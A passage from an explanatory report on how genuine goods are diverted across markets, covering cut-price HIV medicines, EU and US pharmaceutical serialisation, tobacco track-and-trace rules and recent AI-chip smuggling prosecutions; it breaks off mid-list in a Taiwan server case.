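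Brand owners therefore put much of their effort into the first sale. Coach, the handbag company, has limited how many similar bags one customer may buy, because someone buying twelve of the same bag probably plans to resell them. Other companies try to punish dealers who break their contracts. In *How does enforcement deter gray market incidence?*, Antia, Bergen, Dutta and colleagues (2006) used a survey of manufacturers and an experiment to examine whether such punishment works. They distinguished the severity, certainty and speed of punishment. Severity alone had no effect, and enforcement deterred grey marketing only when manufacturers combined several of these elements.

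The tablet example partly explains this, because the size of the fine makes no difference when the chance of being caught is zero. But in the example a larger fine reduces the profit whenever there is any chance of being caught, so severity alone should have some effect. Perhaps dealers ignore penalties that seem unlikely or far off. Either way, a manufacturer that wants to deter diversion has to find the goods and identify the dealer who diverted them.

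A manufacturer can use serial numbers to find out which dealer received a diverted unit. It buys one of its own products from a discount shop and looks up the number. This tracing works because the shop sells openly. Hartlauer even announced in a press campaign that it had obtained 21,000 Silhouette frames abroad. With serial numbers, Silhouette could have traced the frames to its Bulgarian customer, but it would not have known which firms came between that customer and Hartlauer unless those firms had kept records and agreed to share them.

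### Cut-price HIV medicines

In 2001 and 2002, European wholesalers bought HIV medicines that the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had meant for Africa and resold them in Europe. GSK had sold them for use in Senegal, Ivory Coast, the Republic of Congo, Togo and Guinea-Bissau at 10 to 20 percent of the European price. *Profiteers undermine preferential pricing and make millions diverting cheap drugs* (McKerrow, 2002) reports that the 28 shipments cost about $3 million and would have sold for about $18 million in Europe. The medicines were back in Europe within three weeks of reaching African airports.

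A trader who bought at GSK's price, sold at the full European price and paid nothing for transport could have lost five of every six shipments to customs and still broken even. The real margin was smaller, but it was more than enough to pay for bribes and middlemen.

Belgian customs officers uncovered a trade in HIV drugs that GSK had meant for Africa. *Cost price drugs for developing countries are found in Belgian pharmacies* (Dyer, 2002) reported that at least three million doses of one medicine, Combivir, had reached European pharmacies. GSK had set these doses aside for Africa at about £0.50 each, and they sold in Europe for about £3.80. The Advocate (2002) reported about the same number of doses for three medicines combined, with sales in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Patients in Africa missed treatment as a result. GSK said that nearly a quarter of the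 Combivir meant for them had failed to arrive over the previous year, according to the Washington Post's *HIV Drugs for Africa Diverted to Europe* (2002).

*Profiteers resell Africa's cheap AIDS drugs*, a press report republished by Médecins Sans Frontières, describes how investigators then used batch numbers to trace the medicines to pharmacists who had bought them at normal prices without suspecting diversion. The Dutch authorities recalled every batch of Combivir intended for Africa. Batch numbers rarely reveal diversion, but they are much more useful when the maker has reserved a whole batch for one region. Even in this case, they helped only after somebody had become suspicious.

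The pharmacists could not see from the packs that the medicines were meant for Africa. GSK sued Dowelhurst, a British importer that had bought some of GSK's Africa-bound medicines from a Swiss company and sold them to hospitals. The medicines came in 16 consignments, in standard French packaging with a European approval number, according to IPKat (2004), a blog on intellectual property law. Dowelhurst replied that the goods were genuine and had no marking to show traders that they should be kept out of Europe.

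Some of these goods may not have infringed GSK's trade marks. Mondaq's *When Are Goods First Put on the Market in the EEA?* (2003) explains that GSK had supplied nearly 99 percent of them to three buyers whose agents took delivery in France. If the buyers became the owners there, GSK had arguably made its first sale inside the EEA and exhausted its trade mark rights, even though everyone expected the medicines to go to Africa. The High Court refused to decide this part of the case without a trial. In *Glaxo Group Limited v Dowelhurst Limited* (2004), the Court of Appeal also wanted a trial, because the products looked like those on the French home market.

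The High Court granted a limited injunction for the remaining 1 percent, which had gone to a humanitarian scheme with a written promise not to use the goods outside Africa. The judge thought a company in GSK's position should take sensible precautions, such as printing "not for resale in the EEA" on the pack or making the tablets a different colour, so that an honest trader could avoid them.

### A mark that keeps medicines out of Europe

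The European Union had adopted a similar idea two months before that judgment, in *Council Regulation 953/2003* (2003). *Regulation (EU) 2016/793* (2016) consolidated the rules, which cover medicines for HIV/AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis and related infections. A manufacturer can register a medicine if it charges no more than 25 percent of its average factory price in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, or no more than its direct production costs plus 15 percent. It must then put a permanent logo on the packaging or product and on the accompanying documents. The logo shows a winged staff with a coiled serpent inside a circle of twelve stars.

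Importing a registered medicine into the EU is forbidden, except on its way to one of 76 listed countries or in a traveller's luggage for personal use. The procedure for a suspicious shipment is as follows:

1. Customs officers hold the goods for up to 10 working days, or 20 in special circumstances, and inform the manufacturer.
2. A national authority decides whether they are registered cut-price medicines.
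3. If they are, the authority seizes them. It may send them to a listed country as humanitarian aid or have them destroyed.
4. If they are not, or if the authority doesn't decide in time, customs must release them once the importer has completed the usual formalities.

GSK also changed the medicines themselves. The Combivir it registered came in bottles instead of blister packs, and the tablets were red and embossed with "A22". Red tablets are a better safeguard than a logo on a box, because a diverter can replace the box cheaply but can't easily recolour thousands of tablets. Diverters still had a strong incentive to try. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *GSK takes steps to fight HIV drug smuggling* put a month's supply of Combivir at £319 in Britain and £10 in Africa.

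The scheme attracted only one manufacturer. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2016/793* (2016) listed medicines only from GSK and its HIV joint venture, ViiV Healthcare. At a workshop described in EPHA's *Evaluation of the Regulation on Tiered Pricing of Medicines* (2015), participants from industry and health organisations called the regulation a partial failure. They said other companies already used different packaging and that diversion had been illegal anyway.

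The Commission also received no notices of decisions on detained medicines during 2014 and 2015. This might mean that the logo deterred smugglers, that customs officers missed the smuggled medicines, or that hardly anything was left to smuggle. The last explanation has good support, since GSK had licensed other companies to make cheap generic versions, and the European Commission (2014) reported record-low sales of the marked medicines in 2012. The absence of seizures is therefore poor evidence that marking works.

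Still, a destination mark can show that a genuine pack is in the wrong market, which an authenticity test can't. A pharmacist in Rotterdam who sees the winged staff knows, without a scanner or a registry, that the pack should not be on her shelf. A wholesaler who buys such packs will also find it hard to claim that he thought they were ordinary French stock.

The mark works only because a law makes it enforceable. The notice in Kirtsaeng's textbooks was just as clear, but American copyright law still allowed him to resell them. The European logo is also less specific than a registry entry would be. Packs for every listed country carry the same logo, so it does not show whether a dealer has diverted a pack from Uganda to Kenya, and it does not identify the dealer. The regulation requires manufacturers to report yearly export volumes, but not the movements of individual packs.

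A mark can prevent diversion only if someone who objects to the diversion sees it. The pharmacists in 2002 believed they were buying ordinary European stock, and most would presumably have refused a pack with a warning on it, since they could buy the same medicine lawfully. A customer who can't lawfully buy an accelerator would accept a smuggled one even with "not for sale in this country" engraved on the lid.

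## Medicines and tobacco: tracing built for fakes and tracking built for diversion

A legislature can require companies that a brand owner doesn't control to report where the goods have gone. The European Union (EU) and the United States require firms to keep records of individual packs of medicine, and the EU and a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty require pack-level records for cigarettes. Lawmakers wrote the medicine rules mainly to keep fakes away from patients, and the tobacco rules because so many smuggled cigarettes were genuine. The two sets of rules therefore require different information.

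### A pack of tablets in the European Union

The European Union adopted Directive 2011/62/EU after finding more and more medicines "falsified in relation to their identity, history or source". A genuine pack with an invented history can therefore count as falsified. The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which has applied in most member states since February 2019 and covers most prescription medicines. It works as follows:

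1. The manufacturer prints a barcode on the pack and fits a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. The barcode contains a product code, a batch number, an expiry date and a random serial number. A counterfeiter must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the serial number.
2. Before the pack goes on sale, the company licensed to market it uploads these details to a database, along with the countries where it intends to sell the pack.
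3. A wholesaler scans the pack if a customer has returned it, or if it comes from anyone other than the manufacturer, the licensed company or a wholesaler under contract to that company.
4. The pharmacist scans the pack when she supplies it to the patient. If the database contains a matching active number, she deactivates the number and hands over the medicine. If it doesn't, she receives an alert, and she must keep the pack and inform the authorities.

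A pack that takes the usual route may not be scanned between the factory and the pharmacy counter. The pharmacist's scan confirms that the company issued the pack's number and that nobody has deactivated it. It doesn't show which warehouses the pack passed through, because nobody had to record them in the database.

The database lists the intended countries, but a scan in another member state raises no alarm. If a German pharmacist scans a pack meant for Portugal, the German database sends the query through a central hub to the Portuguese one, which confirms the number. This suits a single market in which parallel trade is generally lawful. A parallel trader who relabels packs must deactivate the old numbers and upload new ones, and the hub links the two sets only by batch. An investigator who starts from a relabelled pack can therefore find the batch it came from, but not necessarily its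 original number.

The Commission did add one alert for packs in the wrong market, through an amendment in December 2021. It covered packs labelled for the United Kingdom, some of which were also meant for Cyprus, Ireland or Malta. Anyone who scanned such a pack outside those three countries and Northern Ireland would see a "non-Union pack" warning. The database already held the intended market, so the alert mainly needed a rule about where these packs could go.

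The database also logs every operation on each number. Each firm owns the entries it creates, and the database's operator may read them only with the firm's written agreement or to investigate a suspected fake. National authorities may use the system to supervise the databases, investigate suspected fakes, handle reimbursement and monitor the safety of medicines. Searching for diverted genuine packs isn't one of these permitted uses. It is also outside the evaluation that the European Union ordered, which is to examine trends in falsification and how far the measures keep falsified medicines out.

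### A bottle in the United States

The American rules come from the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, now part of Title 21 of the U.S. Code. They depend on sales records instead of a central list of active serial numbers. Each package carries a serial number, and a firm that sells it must give the buyer the "transaction information", which includes the product, batch, date, and both firms' names and addresses. The seller must also state that it is authorised to trade and has not knowingly shipped an illegitimate product.

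Until November 2023, the seller also had to pass on a history of every earlier sale going back to the manufacturer, known in the trade as a pedigree. The U.S. Code ended that duty after ten years and replaced it with more detailed records of each sale. Firms must now exchange the transaction information electronically and include the serial number of every package. They must also be able to help reconstruct the whole chain of sales if an official asks during a recall or an investigation, or if another authorised firm asks while investigating a suspect product. Packages are therefore traced on request, and no single database shows where they all are.

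A buyer who doubts a package can ask the manufacturer to verify it, and normally gets an answer within 24 hours. Under the Act, verification means only that the manufacturer checks whether the number on the package matches one it assigned. If the manufacturer has reason to believe the package is illegitimate, it must tell the buyer.

The Act treats counterfeit, diverted and stolen medicines as illegitimate, along with any medicine that is the subject of a "fraudulent transaction", which the FDA interprets as one where a trading partner knowingly falsified the tracing information. American law therefore names diversion as a problem much more clearly than the European rules do. But supplying a medicine to a patient doesn't count as a transaction, and the pharmacist doesn't have to deactivate the number, so the official record of a bottle normally ends with its sale to the pharmacy.

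The package-level rules took effect in November 2023, but many firms weren't ready and the FDA gave them more time. Small pharmacies are still exempt from some of the rules. On August 6, 2026, the agency extended their exemption by a year, to November 27, 2027, according to *A Refill on Relief*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The extension gives the agency time to study whether small pharmacies can comply. Under the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a pharmacy is small if its owner has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. The exemption also covers these pharmacies' trading partners where necessary.

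### Three genuine packs that go astray

The table shows what would happen in each system if someone sold a diverted pack to an honest pharmacist. In every row the medicine and its serial number are genuine.

| What happened to the pack | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief took it from a warehouse | Alert at the pharmacy if the company has deactivated the number, otherwise none | The number matches, but a manufacturer that knows of the theft must warn a pharmacist who asks |
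| A wholesaler exported it and a smuggler brought it back | Alert at the pharmacy if the exporter deactivated the number, otherwise none | The number matches, so someone has to check the sales records |
| A patient sold it back to a dealer | Alert at the pharmacy, because the first pharmacist deactivated the number | The number matches, so someone has to check the sales records |

Europe's system is weak against theft because a company can deactivate stolen packs only if it knows their numbers. The rule on stolen packs applies only where the numbers are "known", and the regulation doesn't require wholesalers to record the number of every pack in a delivery. If someone steals forty boxes from a full shelf, the wholesaler may know how many are missing but not their numbers.

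The system relies on wholesalers to scan and deactivate the packs they send outside the EU, as they are required to do. If a wholesaler skips this step, the packs' numbers stay active, like those of packs still in stock in the EU. The database raises no alarm for a number that nobody scans, so it won't show that the packs have left.

Europe's system is much better at catching packs that patients have sold. A pharmacist can reactivate a number only within ten days, on the same premises, and only if she hasn't supplied the pack to the public. A dishonest pharmacist could hand over a pack without scanning it, buy it back and resell it, but this would work only once per pack because the next honest pharmacist would deactivate the number.

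The European database can also catch some diverted goods by treating them as fakes. The HIV medicines that GSK sold cheaply for use in Africa would probably set off an alert for potential falsification in a European pharmacy today, because nobody would have uploaded their numbers. The authorities would then have to work out that the medicine was real.

In both countries, a pack has to reach a participant in the scheme. A patient in Maryland received an authentic bottle of the HIV medicine Biktarvy with a Turkish label. Midpage's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Meritain Health, Inc* (2025), a summary of the resulting lawsuit, reports that the shipment lacked an American product code and any pedigree data. The manufacturer traced the bottle to a pharmacy in Turkey only after it had reached the patient.

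### HIV medicines with invented histories

Gilead Sciences, which makes Biktarvy, uncovered a much larger trade after a Californian pharmacy reported in August 2020 that a patient had returned a bottle with the wrong tablets inside. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a licensed wholesaler in Maryland. According to Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021), Gilead asked Safe Chain for the bottle's pedigree at least five times between August and early February, but Safe Chain refused or didn't answer. Safe Chain handed over the pedigree on February 22, 2021. In the meantime, it had bought more than 8,000 more bottles from the same supplier, Gentek, for over $20 million.

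Some of the bottles were counterfeit. Somebody had emptied real Gilead bottles, filled them with other tablets and glued on copies of the foil seal. A laboratory found that the foil and glue didn't match Gilead's. The substitute was most often quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and one patient who took it was unconscious for 24 hours.

Other bottles contained the right medicine. Judge Donnelly (2023), in *Memorandum Decision and Order*, sets out Gilead's account of where they came from. Collectors bought the bottles for cash from patients who were homeless or addicted to drugs. They removed the pharmacy labels, often leaving a sticky residue, and forged pedigrees. Shell companies sold the bottles to licensed wholesalers, who sold them to pharmacies. When a shell company began to attract attention, it closed and another took its place.

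The tablets in these bottles would have passed a chemical test. Gilead exposed the false pedigrees by comparing them with its own sales records. It sells HIV medicines to only sixteen authorised distributors in the United States, and many of the pedigrees named another firm as the first buyer. Others named a real authorised distributor, but Gilead found that it had never sold that distributor the batches listed, and the distributors agreed. A manufacturer that knows only its first customer for each batch can therefore disprove some false histories, but it needs the later records to find out where the bottles went.

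The case involves several totals, which overlap:

- Gilead counted 85,247 bottles worth more than $250 million over two years. The Hill's *Drugmaker says counterfeit versions of its HIV medicines ended up* notes that these include both fake pills and genuine pills with false documents or tampered packaging.
- One wholesaler, Scripts, sold more than 54,000 bottles with false pedigrees between 2017 and 2021, according to the allegations that Donnelly summarises.
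- Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, bought and resold more than 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and September 2021. They paid over $92.8 million for them, or about $3,300 a bottle.

These totals don't show how many bottles held the right tablets. pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network* mentions only a limited number of reports of the wrong medicine. That is weak evidence about the other bottles, because patients who reported nothing may have received the right tablets or may not have noticed the wrong ones.

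A jury convicted the Boyds in October 2025. In March 2026 the court sentenced Patrick to 18 years in prison and Charles to 20, and ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million, according to *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida. A third defendant, Adam Brosius, had pleaded guilty and received a 97-month sentence. One of Gentek's owners was already serving a 15-year sentence. Weaver (2026) reports in the *Miami Herald* that Gentek had sold the Boyds more than $42 million of black-market HIV medicines. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit medicines, lists the Boyds' case as under appeal.

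Gilead calls all of these bottles counterfeit, including those that contain the right tablets. Donnelly accepted that false pedigrees made the bottles "materially different from genuine bottles", according to IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023). Calling them counterfeit is reasonable, since the dealers had sold used stock as new, but the bottles were also diverted.

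Package-level records should make the same fraud harder. The forger now needs electronic records for a particular serial number, and the distributor he names can check whether it ever sold that bottle. An investigator who traced the number from Gilead would find that another pharmacy had bought a bottle with that number months earlier. But someone has to make these checks, because American pharmacies don't share a list of used numbers. In Europe, the second pharmacist would normally get an alert in less than a second.

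In March 2026, Gilead Sciences told the court in its *Victim Impact Statement* (2026) that dealers were still buying patients' medicines on a large scale and putting them back into the supply chain. The company blamed high profits and a widespread belief that the crime was "safe".

### Why cigarette makers had to follow genuine cigarettes

Tax often makes up most of the price of a cigarette, but manufacturers can export cigarettes untaxed. A smuggler could buy a container supposedly in transit through the EU to a non-EU country, then sell the cigarettes inside the EU without paying the tax. A container holds about 10 million cigarettes, or 500,000 packets, so a tax of €4 a packet would make the diversion worth €2 million. Smugglers had little reason to make fakes when they could buy the real brand untaxed.

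In the 1990s, the tobacco researchers Luk Joossens and Martin Raw compared the world's recorded cigarette exports with its recorded imports. About a third of the exported cigarettes, which were genuine products, never appeared as imports anywhere. Poor statistics could explain some of the gap, but it was far too large for them to be the main cause.

The manufacturers received their full price for every packet, wherever it ended up. The EU accused some of them of helping the smugglers, and in July 2004 it settled its dispute with Philip Morris International. The company agreed to pay about $1.25 billion over twelve years, vet its customers, limit sales to what each market could plausibly consume, and mark its products so that investigators could trace them. It also had to pay more when authorities seized large quantities of its genuine cigarettes. The EU reached similar agreements with Japan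 Tobacco International in 2007 and with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco in 2010.

The payments for seizures gave manufacturers a financial reason to care where their cigarettes went after the sale. Authentication was now also used to determine whether a company had to pay, because it owed nothing for counterfeits of its brands. Critics objected that the companies themselves examined the seized cigarettes and reported whether they were genuine, so they could decide their own liability.

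As the Philip Morris agreement neared expiry, the Commission found that seizures of the company's genuine cigarettes had fallen by about 85 percent between 2006 and 2014. The illicit market as a whole had not shrunk in the same way, because smugglers had replaced the big brands with "cheap whites", cigarettes that factories outside the EU make legally and sell largely to smugglers. The fall in seizures is fairly good evidence that the company gained control of its own supply chain, although seizures also depend on where customs officers look. The EU let the agreement lapse in 2016, after passing a law that covered every manufacturer.

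### The protocol and the two articles

The WHO's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products dates from 2012 and came into force in 2018. Article 8 requires each party to set up a tracking and tracing system for all tobacco products made in or imported into its territory. Every packet of cigarettes must have a unique, secure and non-removable marking. National systems must connect to a global information-sharing point, so that an official in one country can request information about a packet from another.

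The marking must give access to the date and place of manufacture, the machine used, the first customer not affiliated with the manufacturer, and the intended market. The records should also cover the intended shipping route and any known later buyers. These details help an investigator work out where a genuine packet left its planned route, though most would be unnecessary for checking whether the packet is real.

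The EU's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 puts traceability and authentication in separate articles. Article 15 requires a unique identifier on each packet and a record of the packet's movements. Article 16 requires a tamper-proof security feature with visible and invisible elements. Packets made in the EU for export must also carry the identifier, but the security feature is compulsory only on packets for sale inside the EU. This makes sense if the concern about exports is diversion.

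The tracking rules have applied to cigarettes since May 2019, and work as follows:

1. The manufacturer requests codes from an independent issuer that the member state has appointed. The request states the factory, the machine and the intended market.
2. The manufacturer prints a code on each packet and checks that a scanner can read it.
3. Workers pack the packets into cartons, cases and pallets. Each of these can have its own code, linked in the database to the codes inside, so that a wholesaler can record thousands of packets with one scan.
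4. Every firm that handles the goods reports their arrival and departure to the database.
5. The last wholesaler reports which shop it has supplied, and the record ends there.

A pack of medicine might not be scanned between the factory and the pharmacy, whereas each warehouse has to report a packet of cigarettes twice. An official can therefore look up where a cigarette packet should be without having it in hand. The reports cover all genuine packets, including the great majority that customs officers never see.

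### From a seized packet to its last recorded holder

Suppose customs officers in Dublin find 20,000 packets of a well-known brand in a van. They first use the security feature to check that the packets are genuine, because a counterfeiter could have copied a real packet's code. They then look up the codes in the database and find that a Polish factory made the packets for sale in Romania and sent them to a wholesaler in Bucharest, who sold them to another in Constanța. The second wholesaler reported receiving the packets but has never reported sending them on.

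The officers now have a name and an address. According to the records, the packets should still be in the warehouse in Constanța, so its owner has to explain why they are in Dublin. He might be a smuggler, or a thief might have taken them without his noticing. The officers will need ordinary detective work to find out who drove the van and whether the packets changed hands on the way, because the records don't show either.

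An inspector could also have started at the warehouse in Constanța and discovered the loss without a seizure. If the database shows that 50,000 packets have arrived and 25,000 have left, the warehouse should contain 25,000. If she counts only 5,000, 20,000 are missing, and scanning those that remain will show which codes to look for.

A more careful wholesaler would report a false sale. For example, he could claim to have delivered the packets to forty small shops, which don't have to scan them on arrival to confirm it. The database would then list those shops as the last recorded holders. An investigator could still notice that a village kiosk had apparently bought enough cigarettes for a town, or visit the shops and ask. If the shopkeepers are part of the scheme, she may learn nothing more.

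Smugglers can also avoid tracking by buying cigarettes in shops, where the record ends. If a group legally buys cartons in a low-tax country and drives them to a high-tax one, tracking can't show where the cartons went. Buying from shops does limit how many packets the group can collect quickly, which is an improvement on the diversion of a whole container.

### Factories outside the system

Making genuine cigarettes harder to divert also makes other sources more attractive. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, and its police agency, Europol, have described a shift toward illegal factories inside the EU, close to the smokers they supply. These factories don't register or request codes. Their cigarettes may carry a famous brand's name or a name that no legal company uses.

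The tracking database has no record of these cigarettes. An officer who finds a packet without a valid code knows it is illegal, but has no last recorded holder to visit. The security feature is more useful here because it helps officers identify counterfeits of legal brands. To find the factory, investigators have to look for deliveries of tobacco leaf, filters and cigarette paper, or for the machines, which the WHO protocol also tries to control through licences and checks on customers.

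Tracking can still be working despite this shift, because a smuggler who has to build and hide a factory faces more expense and risk than one who diverts a container. The number of illegal cigarettes on the street is a poor measure of a tracking system, since some of them were never recorded in it. A better measure would be how many seized genuine packets came from each registered warehouse, and whether that number is falling.

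Illegal factories matter much less for goods that criminals can't make themselves. They are less likely to undermine a chip registry, for example, because nobody can make a modern accelerator chip the way a few dozen people can make cigarettes in a rented barn.

### Who should run the records

The European Commission requires manufacturers to pay for the European medicines database and to set up the non-profit bodies that manage it, with national authorities supervising. Manufacturers lose money and reputation to fake medicines, so they have good reason to want the checks to work.

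The tobacco protocol, by contrast, forbids governments from delegating their tracking duties to the tobacco industry and allows their officials to deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary. A company that profits from genuine cigarettes wherever they are sold shouldn't control the records that would show it had oversupplied a market.

Much of the dispute has been about Codentify, a coding system that Philip Morris developed and shared with its three largest rivals. Anna Gilmore and colleagues at the University of Bath argued in 2018 that the companies had promoted it to governments through front groups and third parties to gain control of tracking worldwide. The companies had transferred the system to a firm called Inexto in 2016, but critics doubted Inexto's independence because some of its staff had worked on Codentify for the industry.

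The companies reply that illicit trade harms them too, because smuggled cigarettes compete with the ones they sell legally. They also point out that they know their own production lines better than any official, and that a system will produce bad data if it slows the machines or misreads codes. These engineering points are fair, but they don't answer the objection about control, because a company can help install a scanner without choosing who stores the results.

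The EU settled on a compromise. Manufacturers pay for the equipment and the auditors, and sign contracts with the firms that store their data. The Commission must approve both the auditors and the storage firms, and the rules limit the storage firms' ties to the industry. Health campaigners say this still gives the industry too much influence and breaches the protocol. The Commission maintains that the independence tests, and a central database that authorities can search, keep the system under public control. Much depends on how strictly the Commission enforces the tests, because storage firms have an incentive to please large customers they want to keep.

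### What it takes to follow genuine goods

Medicine rules require pharmacists to check individual packs, which they can do with a list of valid, unused numbers. A scheme for following genuine goods must record each unit when it is made, including where it is allowed to go. Every later holder must then report receiving it and passing it on.

Both the seller and the buyer should report a transfer. If only the seller reports it, as with deliveries to tobacco shops, he can name a buyer who has never heard of the goods. If the buyer must confirm, the seller remains responsible until she does, so a dishonest seller has to find an accomplice or create a fake company. The shell companies in the Gilead case show that smugglers will create fake companies, so somebody also has to check who the registered firms are.

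Records must continue for as long as an item is worth diverting. Cigarette tracking can stop at the shop because a packet is worth little and is soon smoked. American medicine records stop at the pharmacy, and dealers have made a business of buying bottles from patients. An accelerator can run for years and its owner can resell it at any time, so its record would have to stay open until someone has verified that it was destroyed.

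A missing report also has to trigger an investigation. The unique number on a European medicine pack can stay active until the pack expires without anyone asking where the pack is. A tracking scheme could instead set a date by which each holder must confirm that it still has the item, and list the holders that don't. The authority also needs the legal right to search the records for diversion. The European medicines database already records each pack's intended market, but its rules give officials little scope for such searches.

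Even complete records contain only what people have reported. The wholesaler in Constanța can report every month that he has 25,000 packets, and if some are missing, the records won't show it until an inspector counts them.

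## Genuine chips in forbidden places: what the cases show

Electronics have nothing like the pack-level records that the European Union requires for cigarettes. Smugglers have diverted both cheap chips and servers full of accelerators. A cheap chip usually carries a batch number but no serial number, and its later holders don't have to report where it went. A server does have a serial number, and its seller may make the buyer promise in writing not to resell it.

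### Western parts in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports of a wide range of electronics to Russia. Investigators then took apart the weapons Russia was firing. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, counted at least 450 different foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. American companies had made more than 300 of them, and at least 80 were subject to American export controls.

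Russia has kept finding suppliers. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, contained a small Nvidia module for running AI models. In October 2025, President Zelensky said the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in one night contained 102,785 foreign-made components. That figure is presumably the number of weapons of each type multiplied by the parts found in earlier examples, since nobody could count that many parts in wreckage overnight. It shows how much Russia depends on foreign electronics but doesn't identify the sellers.

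To find the sellers, investigators start with the markings. A chip typically has a part number, a date code and a batch code printed on top. A date code of 2231, for example, means the 31st week of 2022. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, recorded more than 290 foreign components in a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. The latest date code was from March 2023, so North Korea can't have finished the missile before then. Date codes also help distinguish diverted chips from old stock. Russia may have bought a chip from 2019 lawfully, but if it has a chip from 2023 that the ban covers, somebody got around the ban.

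The maker can look up the batch code of a chip found in a weapon in its sales records. Suppose it sold that batch of 20,000 chips to three distributors, who resold them to 400 customers. The distributors may know every customer's name, but they usually can't tell which one received the chip in the weapon. The trail often stops there, or one step later, at a trading company in Hong Kong or Turkey that won't answer questions or no longer exists. If the weapon's builder has ground off the markings, tracing can't start because there is no batch code to look up.

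The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips often turned up in Russian weapons. In September 2024, its majority staff criticised the four companies for doing too little to audit their distributors. The criticism seems fair, although such an audit covers only the first of several sales between the factory and Russia.

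Authentication has a modest use here. If a maker suspects that a recovered part is counterfeit, a test can show whether it is before anyone searches the sales records. Russian buyers probably need the test more, because Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in October 2022 that 40 percent of the chips arriving from China were defective, compared with 2 percent before the war.

### Companies that bought for someone else

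Accelerators should be easier to track than five-dollar chips, because each one costs tens of thousands of dollars and the seller usually asks who will use it. Since October 2022, exporters have also needed an American licence to send the most advanced ones to China. In most of the recent prosecutions, the defendants allegedly evaded both the seller's checks and the licence requirement by lying about the buyer.

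In the Florida case, four people allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal, to buy accelerators and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group exported 400 Nvidia A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group received more than $3.89 million from China and never applied for a licence.

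One of the four defendants supplied accelerators through his own company in Alabama. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. A manufacturer that recorded only its sales to licensed distributors would have found nothing wrong in its records.

Prosecutors announced the Florida charges in November 2025. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* reported that the president announced a few weeks later that certain Chinese companies would be able to buy the same chips. This doesn't excuse earlier exports without a licence, but it means that whether an H200 shipment was legal could depend on the month it was exported.

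The Thailand-route case involved much larger orders, and the smugglers never got the goods. In October 2023, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the deal went wrong when the seller arranged a compliance review by email and the man asked it to copy in his two partners. The seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included.

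The chip's manufacturer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't, and the sale fell through. In April 2024, the same man tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that deal also failed. Prosecutors filed criminal complaints against all three men in March 2026, and by March 25 one was under arrest and the others had surrendered. The two failed deals are good evidence that asking about the buyer can work, at least when the people involved are careless, as they were here in copying their Chinese partner into the email.

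### Through Malaysia and Singapore

Prosecutors allege that servers bought by Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, reached China. Its owner was arrested on October 1, 2026, after an investigation by the FBI and other federal investigators. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) summarises the indictment, which covers 2023 and 2024. Earthmade allegedly bought the servers, named permissible end users and destinations in its documents, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies.

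A shipping company is normally paid to move goods, so a payment from the shipping company should have looked strange to anyone who saw both the invoices and the bank records. In one transaction, the owner ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them. At that average price, about $281,000 per server, the full $300 million would cover more than a thousand servers. The true number could be quite different, because the servers held anything from data-centre accelerators to gaming cards. The owner faces three charges and has not yet stood trial.

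Transit countries are useful to smugglers because a shipment can look lawful when it leaves. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (December 2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to either country needed no licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Smugglers can respond by using another country or by setting up an American buyer, as the Florida group allegedly did.

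### The servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan

In the Taiwan case, the sellers had strict checks, but some of the people responsible for them were allegedly part of the scheme. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Only companies on Nvidia's whitelist may buy servers with its B300 accelerators from Super Micro, the American company that builds them. Buyers must document the end user and the use, and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight, staff from both companies must inspect the site. The scheme allegedly worked as follows:

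1. Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer, got onto the whitelist by means that prosecutors have not disclosed.
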